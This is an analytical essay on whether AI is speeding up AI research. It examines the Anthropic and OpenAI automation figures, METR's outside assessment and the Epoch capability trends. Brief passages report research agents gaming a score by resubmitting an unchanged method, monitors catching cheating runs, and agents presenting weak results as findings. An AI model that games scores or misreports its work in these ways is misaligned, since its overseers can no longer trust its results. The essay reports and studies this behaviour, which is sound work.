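When scores are noisy, a method can also come out on top by luck. If 150 methods are equally good and each gets one noisy score, the best score will typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that some AI agents doing research resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. Resubmitting can raise a benchmark score, but it can't make a wrong proof correct.

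Companies also try ideas on small models first, because a full-sized training run ties up a large share of their chips, but some ideas that help a small model do nothing for a large one. Human researchers face the same noise and the same doubt about whether results will hold at full size, and they have made rapid progress anyway. But AI's main advantage over them is the number of ideas it can produce and try, and that advantage matters less when each trial uses scarce compute.

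### Two experiments with the same model

Two tests of AI as a researcher came out in the summer of 2026. Both used Claude Opus 4.8, and the results were nearly opposite.

Chen and colleagues, two of whom have ties to Anthropic, tested whether agents could fix ten alignment failures, which are ways a model behaves badly despite its developers' intentions. The ten included deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each read a survey of earlier work and a shared leaderboard, proposed a method, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agent repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

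For each benchmark the program calculated what share of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would score 0.4, compared with 0.57 for an ordinary average, so neglecting one benchmark lowered the score considerably. The program also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

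The agents made progress on all ten failures. In every case the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Even these larger models were small by current standards, since the originals had only two to seven billion parameters. Monitors caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and Chen and colleagues excluded those runs.

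They also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea for the same benchmarks. People submitted ideas for seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the best AI method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. As Chen and colleagues make clear, the comparison favored the AI, because the people could not test and revise their ideas and the AI's score was the best of roughly 150. More surprisingly, agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction. A poor starting point apparently matters little when each attempt takes half an hour.

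*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research that has no automatic score. The agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent got six days, $3,000 of model usage, computing for experiments and internet access. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed what the agents wrote. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers, and the reviewers had already spent months on the same questions.

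The agents did all the engineering without help. Their papers scored two and one out of six, both clear rejections. They proposed directions much like those of the human researchers, but tested them on tiny handmade or synthetic datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, never got an acceptance, and responded mostly by adding caveats. They stopped with hours left and more than half their model budget unspent.

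Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. The AI reviewers had no such stake and raised many of the same problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, also failed in nearly all the same ways when tested on one of the questions, so the problems were not specific to Claude or the software around it.

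| | Fixing alignment failures | Answering open research questions |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of success | People had chosen three to five benchmarks | The agent had to decide what would settle the question |
| Time to a result | About 30 minutes of training, then a score | Up to the agent, within six days |
| Attempts | Roughly 150 scored methods | One paper |
| After a failure | A fresh session tried something else | The agent had to notice and start over |

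The easy check explains part of the difference, but the number of attempts also matters. An agent with poor judgement can still do well if it gets 150 tries and a program throws away the 149 worst. The agents writing papers had to discard their own bad attempts, which was what they were worst at. People had also done much of the hard thinking in the alignment experiment before it began. When the agents in that experiment worked with only one benchmark, their fixes didn't generalise, so the method depended on people having chosen several different benchmarks.

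Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who led the NeurIPS test with Kirgis and others, have long doubted forecasts of sudden AI progress. They and their co-authors conclude that the frontier models of that summer could not solve open-ended research questions that take weeks. The team plans to repeat the test with some of the stronger models released since. In November, METR found that newer models could not design a useful evaluation, which suggests that the weakness still remained then.

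Together, the two experiments suggest that AI research will speed up fastest where a company can turn it into tasks that can be scored quickly, which could be a large part of the work. For the rest, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that where nobody can reliably judge the work, AI agents doing research may produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. That would be worse than slow progress, because the company would think it was further along than it was.

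### Whether discoveries have sped up in public

If Patel is right that AI will advance first in fields where results can be checked, the effect should show up in public records of discovery. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR, plots every data series they could find and checks whether the slope changed in 2026. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

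The clearest change is in computer security. The maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed six vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Cunningham and Rush could confirm that AI had found 18 of them. Disclosed vulnerabilities in the file-transfer tool cURL rose from nine to 36 in under half a year. The number of vulnerabilities in the more serious categories generally grew more slowly, and so did the number that attackers used.

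In mathematics, they found that progress has probably sped up, though this is hard to measure. Monthly submissions to the preprint server arXiv in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examined arXiv papers in June and found no sign that they contained more figures, tables or theorems than before. The fastest growth was in papers about AI itself.

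METR found no clear acceleration in the third group of series, which concerns making programs and algorithms more efficient. This is awkward for Patel's argument, because two of the seven series are small-scale AI research. In the nanoGPT contest, people compete to train a small language model to a set quality in the least time on fixed hardware. In the other, they do the same with a program that classifies small images from a set called CIFAR-10. Both have a precise goal and a check that takes minutes or less. AI set a new CIFAR-10 record, cutting the previous time of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, but people had made jumps of that size before. The five nanoGPT contributions attributed to AI made up a small share of the total progress.

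So being easy to check is evidently not enough for a field to see rapid AI progress. METR suggests several possible reasons. People may simply have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities than on these contests, or AI may be better at some kinds of search than others. The quality of the data also varies. The contests may also have had less left to find, since competitors had worked on them for years, while old software contained many bugs that nobody had looked for.

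The remaining explanation, which would support Patel's argument, is that the discoveries are happening but the companies keep them secret. They have good reason to, because a more efficient training method is worth a lot of money. Their published results are mixed. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system made one important calculation in training Gemini 23% faster, but this reduced total training time by 1%. METR's public series end in August, before the most striking mathematical results, so they can't show whether AI research made similar progress in the autumn.

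### From AI research to every other field

Even if AI becomes better than people at AI research, it would still have to excel in most other fields to count as powerful AI. Mowshowitz expects that to follow quickly, because a company could have a superhuman AI researcher work on building the more general system.

Patel gives the most explicit account of how this would happen. He admits that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and jokes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. Yet GPT-6 does almost everything far better than GPT-3 did, and he imagines automated research achieving another advance of that size in a single year. Improvements in AI also tend to carry over to other tasks. Researchers developed the transformer to improve machine translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too. Reasoning models work through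 a problem at length before they answer. Researchers first developed them on school mathematics and simple programming, and people now use them for much else.

Progress in AI has spread to other fields before, but unevenly. Models that help prove famous theorems still grade philosophical arguments worse than people do, as METR found in November. Patel also expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. But each environment needs a way to score the work, which is easy for code and hard for a film edit, a negotiation or a hiring decision. Having more engineers doesn't make it easier to define a good edit. An AI could do the scoring, but its judgment would then limit how good the trained model could become.

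People can learn new work on the job. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* gives the example of a driver who needed 50 supervised hours at the wheel, little more than a working week, to qualify for a licence in Florida. If automated research produced a model that learned new work that fast, nobody would have to build an environment for every job. Patel argued for a year and a half that models are much less useful without this ability. The last step of the argument depends heavily on whether automated researchers can develop models that have it. Patel's video game measure might detect the ability if the measure includes how quickly a model learns. His *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) reports that Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects AI that can beat any game on the Steam store by 2027. But a model could learn to beat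 those games through enormous amounts of practice rather than by learning quickly.

#### Fields where the check is slow

In much of science, it can take a very long time to confirm a good idea. Dwarkesh Podcast's *How science actually progresses* gives the example of Aristarchus, who proposed in the third century BC that the Earth goes round the Sun. His critics answered that the stars should then appear to shift during the year, a shift that is real but that nobody measured until 1838. Scientists had accepted the idea long before that, so they must have some way of judging theories before the decisive evidence arrives. Nobody knows how to reward a model for this kind of judgment, because nobody can say exactly how it works.

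In biology, models can answer questions well without greatly improving laboratory results. Leading models beat human experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. The researchers registered their analysis in advance, had independent judges assess the results, and found no significant difference between novices with and without access to the models. The models were those of mid-2025, and a trial can miss a modest benefit. The trial also tested only beginners, whereas powerful AI could direct experienced technicians or robots. Still, anyone who had seen only the benchmarks would have expected the models to help a good deal.

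It can also be hard to tell what the AI contributed. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). If so, the discovery included years of human laboratory work and is poor evidence that AI can make discoveries without it.

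In a 2024 essay, Amodei lists five things that limit how much extra intelligence can achieve. Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have too few measurements to choose between their many theories. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Laws, habits and people's reluctance slow things down, and the laws of physics can't be changed. He expects greater intelligence to make it possible to get around many, but not all, of these limits over time, for example through better experiments.

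Most of these limits would slow what powerful AI achieves without delaying its arrival, but a model that had to learn laboratory skills from slow experiments would arrive later. To know whether its model is better than a Nobel laureate at biology, a company would need results from biology, which come slowly. The model might therefore exist for some time before anyone could be sure that it met the definition.

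#### LeCun's case against language models

Transformer quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who left Meta in 2025, as saying, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." He thinks a system that learns mainly by predicting text doesn't learn enough about how the physical world behaves to plan actions in it. He wants to build "world models" instead, which learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who did much to show how well scaling works, also says the field has returned to an "age of research" in which bigger computers alone won't be enough.

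Transformer also points out that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. The evidence from 2026 is hard to reconcile with any strong version of LeCun's view, at least for work people do with symbols on a screen. It fits better with a weaker version limited to physical tasks and learning from little experience, where current models still do badly.

Amodei could be right about the date even if LeCun is right about language models. The January argument requires language models to be good enough researchers to find whatever design comes next, even if that design isn't a language model. If it is a new combination of known parts, as the transformer perhaps was, a thorough search with plenty of compute might find it soon. But if it requires an idea as new as curved space was to geometry, finding it will take an ability that Ord says nobody has yet seen in AI.

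## Reading the laboratories' own figures on AI-led research

If AI is taking over AI research, the companies that build it will know long before anyone else. In September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI published measurements of how much of their research work they give to AI. These measurements bear more directly on Amodei's claim than the share of code written by AI does, because they also cover work such as running experiments and analysing results. But each company chose what to count, and some of the figures measure something much narrower than their names suggest.

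### What Claude does when it "leads"

Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which it calls a prototype, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It went through Slack messages and other internal records of its work, and had its own Claude models rate how much of that work AI had done on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5. The table takes its descriptions and shares from Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

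| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Ranges from nothing to less than AL3 | under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Performs large parts of a task under close human direction | at least 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | Finds the problem, decides what to do, and develops, tests and deploys the solution alone | none |

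The share at AL4 was under 1% in February, so it has risen very fast. But the word "leads" can wrongly suggest that Claude sets the direction. At AL4, a person still decides that the task is worth doing, writes the prompt and supervises the work, like a manager who gives a contractor a short brief.

The index doesn't measure speed, but if its shares correspond to working time, they imply a rough limit on how much the work Claude leads can speed up research. If the 26% that Claude now leads took no human time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace, people would also have to get through the other 74% about one and a half times as fast. Most of that work is at AL3, where AI helps but a person stays closely involved. This fits METR's finding in the autumn. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI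 to speed up its own development?*, much of the acceleration came from researchers using AI as an assistant.

Claude's share of tasks also depends on the total number of tasks, which agents can increase. If a team of people leads 100 tasks and then adds 35 new ones for Claude to lead, Claude's share goes from zero to 26%, although people still lead 100. In August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and Anthropic's staff do use Claude for work they would otherwise have skipped. In April Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. As with the Bun port, nobody would otherwise have done the work.

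Using written records could also raise the share. An agent logs everything it does, whereas a researcher who realises on a walk that an experiment is pointless may leave no record except a cancelled job. Because the raters are Claude models, a new version may also rate the same work differently from an old one. Anthropic could check for this by having people rate a random sample without knowing what the model decided.

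Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, who extrapolates the index and calculates that Claude would lead research at Anthropic by mid-2027 and that research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. The result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 51% in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches 92%. Neither curve accounts for the likelihood that the last tasks to be automated will be the hardest for AI. Even at 100%, AL4 would involve a human supervisor for every task.

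### From three times to 52 times on one task

Anthropic has also run the same small experiment with each new model. The company gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

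Speed-ups multiply, so a rise from 3 to 52 does not mean that research ability improved seventeenfold. If a program is slow for several separate reasons, a programmer who removes one of them might triple its speed. Removing two more of the same size and a fourth that doubles the speed gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2, or 54. If the gains were of this kind, Mythos Preview found about four improvements where Opus 4 had found one. That is still a big advance in a year, and Mythos Preview's result is more than a skilled person manages in a working day.

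The starting code must also contain that much waste. Anthropic warns in a footnote that the size of the speed-up depends greatly on how much room for improvement the starting code has, and that nobody should read it as a speed-up of real training. Expert engineers have worked on real training code for years because every wasted hour costs a lot of money. If that code already runs its chips at 40% of their theoretical maximum speed, for example, even a perfect rewrite that does the same calculations can make it only 2.5 times as fast. AI's small contribution to the nanoGPT contest fits Anthropic's warning, since competitors had already spent years removing waste from a similar program.

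Amdahl's law applies here too, since faster code shortens only the part of research spent running that code. The test is therefore much better for comparing models, which is how Anthropic recommends using it, than for estimating how fast Anthropic's research is progressing.

Anthropic's other experiment that April gave the agents more freedom. They studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and designed all the experiments themselves. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, so these agents, like those that Chen and colleagues tested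 in the summer, did very well at raising a score that somebody else had defined. Their method also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", its term for a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction". Some of these tasks would take a skilled person several days. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised such a system by September 2026 and a more capable automated researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The company set the goal and the deadline itself, and used its own measurements to judge that it had met them.

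The words "well-defined" and "under human direction" make the definition fairly easy to satisfy. An agent that needs a person to correct it several times can still qualify, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved such help. Human interns need help too, so the name isn't unreasonable, but few companies would expect hiring interns alone to double their research output.

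OpenAI reports that its median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used them only modestly at the start of 2026. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that would come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively. These sums show that researchers find agents worth running, at least when they don't have to pay for them, but they don't measure what the company got for the money. OpenAI's own costs are also probably lower than its prices.

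Until June the agents' total running time was below the researchers' total working time. By mid-August the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI counts a workday as eight hours, so this is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent per researcher running day and night. An agent that watches a training run from evening to morning accounts for two workdays by itself, and monitoring runs is one of the uses that grew most. eWeek says the figure shows "how much work OpenAI is handing to agents", which is different from how many researchers they could replace. The figure could also understate the agents' contribution, because an agent may do in ten minutes what takes a person a day.

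OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, from deciding what to study to communicating the results. Output in every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of the total. This is some evidence that people still do most of the choosing, though a decision can take one sentence while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines. Researchers also ask each other for help less often, which is better evidence of a real change. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, and attendance fell so far in 2026 that one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal technical support channel fell too, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those requests went instead. Nobody had a reason to inflate these numbers, and they suggest that agents have removed a real delay.

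The number of experiments per active researcher also reached a record in August. OpenAI points out that it had far more compute than in 2025, so the extra experiments may be due as much to chips as to agents. Chips still seem to have been scarce that month. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week Astra's share of the chips in the affected kind of training fell by 59%. Researchers immediately used about 85% of the freed chips for other models. If OpenAI had mainly lacked people to design and run experiments, more of those chips would have stood idle. More agents can't relieve a shortage of chips, except by helping researchers use chips better.

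OpenAI doesn't use any of this to estimate how many times faster research has become. It expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its usage figures, because researchers will spend more and more of their time on the work that AI does worst.

### Has Anthropic doubled its pace?

Anthropic estimates how many times faster AI progress has become, because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what safeguards its models need, requires a judgement about this. The policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", defined as two years of AI progress in one year. During 2026, Anthropic's estimates moved towards that threshold, and METR's estimates then reached it.

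In its February risk report, Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of its own staff, that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument and found the survey of little use because it had too few participants, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR criticised the report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially long before it automated all of it. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR then wrote a second assessment, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, to reflect the changes Anthropic planned for the public version.

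In its August report, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before, partly because its newest models had reached the top of its best task-based tests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe that AI had doubled its speed.

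Anthropic later published higher estimates in its system cards, the documents it publishes about each new model. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate was at least 1.5 in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in late September, and about 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the pace at roughly twice that of earlier years. Ajeya Cotra, whose colleagues at METR did the assessment, commented that on her reading of their findings and Anthropic's policy, the threshold "has already been crossed".

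Anthropic's August statement and METR's estimate compare today's pace with different things, so the difference between them doesn't show that Anthropic understated its speed, though it may have. Anthropic compared its pace with how fast it would be moving now without AI. METR compared it with how fast Anthropic's models improved in the past, when the company also had fewer staff and less compute. METR thinks AI caused most of the extra speed but not necessarily all of it. If the old pace was 1, the new pace is 2 and AI caused half of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.5 without AI, so AI makes it 2/1.5, or about 1.33, times as fast. If AI caused all of the increase, the factor is 2. Anthropic could therefore have made two years of ordinary progress in one year while its August statement remained true. Whether it has crossed its threshold depends on which comparison its policy uses.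 It also depends on the true figure, which is uncertain enough that METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

The staff's own estimates have gone up much faster. In the company's March poll, the median answer was about four times as much output as without AI. In the autumn, staff using the best internal model gave an average of about 12 times. The Indian Express describes that as double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. So the self-reports tripled in little more than half a year. Nobody has found that Anthropic's models improve anything like 12 times as fast as they used to. The gap probably has two causes. People overestimate how much AI helps them, and a large gain in one person's output becomes a small gain for the company when everyone is waiting for the same chips or decisions.

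Outsiders objected to the fourfold estimate as soon as it appeared. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offered a best guess of about 1.55, with low confidence. This figure uses a stricter measure, roughly how much faster the staff would have to work without AI to achieve as much. The post also suggests that Anthropic employees who have thought carefully about the question would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. If so, the median of a quick poll is a poor guide even to what the company's own experts believe.

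Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was "hard to say exactly". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the statement. He promised a report from Anthropic "in the coming weeks" on how fast the company is progressing and where it stands relative to the policy. To settle the matter, Anthropic would have to state in that report which of the two comparisons the threshold uses.

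### Questions for the next figure

More such figures will follow, since Anthropic plans to publish its index regularly and OpenAI wants the law to require companies to track their progress. Readers can learn a lot by checking what the key word in each figure means. Anthropic reported that in May Claude succeeded at 76% of the "most open-ended" tasks that its staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months. Yet Claude Opus 4.8 failed at open-ended research in the test by Kirgis and colleagues. Anthropic's example seems to explain the difference. A routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and within two hours Claude traced the crashes to one obscure setting and confirmed a fix. The task was open-ended in the sense that nobody had told Claude where to look. But it was easy to see whether the jobs still crashed, and research questions rarely have such a clear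 sign of success. A Claude model also judged whether each session had succeeded, so it would help to know how often the engineers agreed with it.

A percentage also depends on which cases were chosen. Anthropic tested whether Claude has research taste by going back to 129 moments when a researcher took a wrong turn. It showed a model the work up to that point, asked for the next step, and had another Claude, which was shown how the session ended, choose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. The judge preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Together, the results imply that Mythos Preview would match the researchers overall only if they took a wrong turn at about two thirds of their decisions, so the 64% alone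 doesn't show that Claude has better taste than they do. Anthropic discloses all this and claims only an early sign of improving judgement.

An estimate of acceleration can depend heavily on where the "before" period ends. In the spring, Anthropic used its capabilities index to estimate how much faster its models had been improving since a given release. Counting from Opus 4.5, growth had risen from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. Counting from Opus 4.6, it had risen from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. The second estimate rests on about two months of progress and a single large jump, so the first deserves far more trust. Outsiders can't recalculate either one. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted the index from Epoch's public version but added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and the resulting scores are not comparable with the public ones.

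The companies have reasons to prefer both high and low figures. A high figure supports what Anthropic has told investors, but it also brings the company closer to a threshold in its own safety policy and gives its critics a reason to demand a slowdown. Anthropic therefore has some reason to prefer a low figure in a risk report, so it is worth comparing what a company tells shareholders with what it writes about risk in the same months. Competition also gives companies a reason to withhold the details. McCandlish defended the cuts to METR's published findings partly by arguing that explaining what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster.

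Outside review helps most when the reviewers can see the evidence and publish their disagreement, as METR did in its criticism of the February survey. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, had the power to request such a review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

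## Weighing METR's outside assessment of Anthropic

Amodei's January argument depends on AI having sped up progress. METR estimates in its assessment of 5 November 2026 that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the increase. Outsiders can partly test the first number with public data, but they mostly have to trust METR's judgement on the second because Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published version.

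### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

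METR saw much that companies normally keep secret. Its list, quoted by Mowshowitz, includes unreleased models' scores, the history of efficiency gains in pre-training and reinforcement learning, and training compute in many areas. METR also saw headcount, records of which staff contributed to which advances, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. The two Anthropic researchers who METR believes know the most about measuring this acceleration met its team often, collected data and did some of the analysis.

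Their help surely improved the study, but it also means that much of METR's information came through two employees of the company it was assessing. METR called its pipeline of information "relatively narrow" and disclosed that Anthropic had refused a small number of its data requests, as The Indian Express reports. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks also amounts to only about half a year of one person's work.

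METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, explains why a marked acceleration would be surprising. Returns to research diminish and progress depends on growing compute, so some other input would have to grow remarkably to speed up overall progress. Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe that such an acceleration had happened, though some disagreement remained. Their conclusion deserves a little more trust because METR did not expect it at the outset.

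### From index scores to a factor of 1.9

The published estimate uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. The calculation is simple:

1. Give each Anthropic model its AECI score, including the unreleased ones.
2. Plot the scores against time.
3. Fit one slope to the period before October 2025 and another to the period since.
4. Divide the later slope by the earlier one.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Anthropic's best model scored 100 in October 2023, 120 in October 2025 and 139 in October 2026. The score rose by 10 points a year in the first period and 19 in the second, a ratio of 1.9. That is about as much progress in the last year as in the two years before it, which is how METR describes the real data.

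The ratio in this example also depends heavily on the earlier slope. If the score had risen by 13.5 points a year before October 2025 instead of 10, the same 19-point rise in the last year would give a ratio of only 1.4.

METR's published figures answer slightly different questions, and it is easy to confuse them.

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | Ratio of the two slopes for Anthropic's models |
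| 1.5 to 2.8 | 95% confidence interval for that ratio |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | Range of estimates when METR analysed the data in other ways |
| 1.4 | Ratio when METR included models from all developers |
| About 2, possibly 1.3 or 3 | METR's overall judgement, which also draws on redacted evidence |

The confidence interval covers the scatter of the models around the fitted lines, but not the possibility that two straight lines are the wrong shape or that the benchmarks measure the wrong thing. The range across analyses covers some of this uncertainty, because METR tried different statistical methods, changed the set of benchmarks and left out certain models. 80,000 Hours reports that almost every version still came out near two, so a result of 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, was possible but unusual.

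### Why the public index shows no such change

Epoch AI's public index rose at about its earlier rate through September 2026. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch estimated that the best score was growing by about 15 points a year. Using data up to 1 September 2026, it estimated growth of 14 points a year since September 2024. The record rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Time horizons don't show the pace of progress doubling either. In their November tests of public models, Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of about 3.6 months (roughly 110 days), which is no shorter than the 89 days METR gave in January for models released since 2024.

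Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) did find an acceleration, but an earlier one. The researchers fitted straight lines and upward-bending curves to four measures of capability, then checked which best predicted data they had held back. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so it already includes much of that change.

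The usual explanation for the difference is that Epoch can score only models it can use. METR's data include three unreleased models (Models 2, 3 and 4 in its report) that finished training between July and October and are better than any released model. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the acceleration is visible only when such models are included.

This can explain only part of the difference, because a constant delay between training and release would only postpone the speed-up in the public index. If Anthropic's pace doubled in October 2025 and its models reached the public four months after training, the public scores should have started to rise faster in February 2026. Their rate of increase could look unchanged in September only if the delay was close to a year, if it had grown, or if most of the acceleration was very recent. The delay may well have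 grown, since Model 2 finished training in July and was still unreleased in November. But Anthropic had already estimated 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR explained that its figure was higher because it had added newer unreleased models. Those models account for the step from 1.7 to 1.9, which leaves most of the gap unexplained.

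A larger part probably comes from comparing Anthropic with its own past rather than the industry's. METR's ratio falls to 1.4 when all developers' models are included. METR's two possible explanations, reported in Bot Mutiny, are that Anthropic's earlier figures understate how good its models were, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

If the first reason is right, 1.9 looks too high, because some of the rise since October 2025 would only be Anthropic catching up. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. For example, if Anthropic benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did, its earlier slope would include a period of slow growth that had already ended for the industry as a whole. If the second reason is right, 1.4 looks too low, because competitors' scores would exaggerate what their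 models can do and Anthropic's scores would measure real progress better.

The industry's figure is in some ways more relevant to judging when powerful AI will arrive, because a company that is behind can speed up by adopting what others have already shown to work, without bringing the first powerful AI any closer. However, METR's wider comparison includes Anthropic's secret models but not OpenAI's or Google's, so it may miss recent progress elsewhere.

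Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, used public data to test whether catching up or benchmark tuning could explain away METR's finding. He expected to cast doubt on the finding but says he ended up convinced by it, according to 80,000 Hours.

### Ord's one-off jump

Toby Ord, who had earlier questioned what AI's proofs show, made the best objection to the statistics. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than the models before it, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Ord calculates that, after allowing for such a jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. METR got the same number in a different way, by including all developers.

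In the invented example, suppose 5 of the 19 points gained since October 2025 came from one unusually large training run. Ordinary progress then supplied the other 14, which is 1.4 times the old rate of 10 points a year. The fitted line is steep because the jump falls within a short period, and it would flatten as more models came out.

Anthropic's figures from the spring contain a jump of roughly the size Ord needs. When the company released Claude Opus 4.7, it fitted a line to eight earlier models, and the line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, equal to about five months of progress at the old rate, compared with six months in the invented example. Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview, was only one point above the line. In the spring, the case for acceleration therefore depended very heavily on one model, Mythos Preview.

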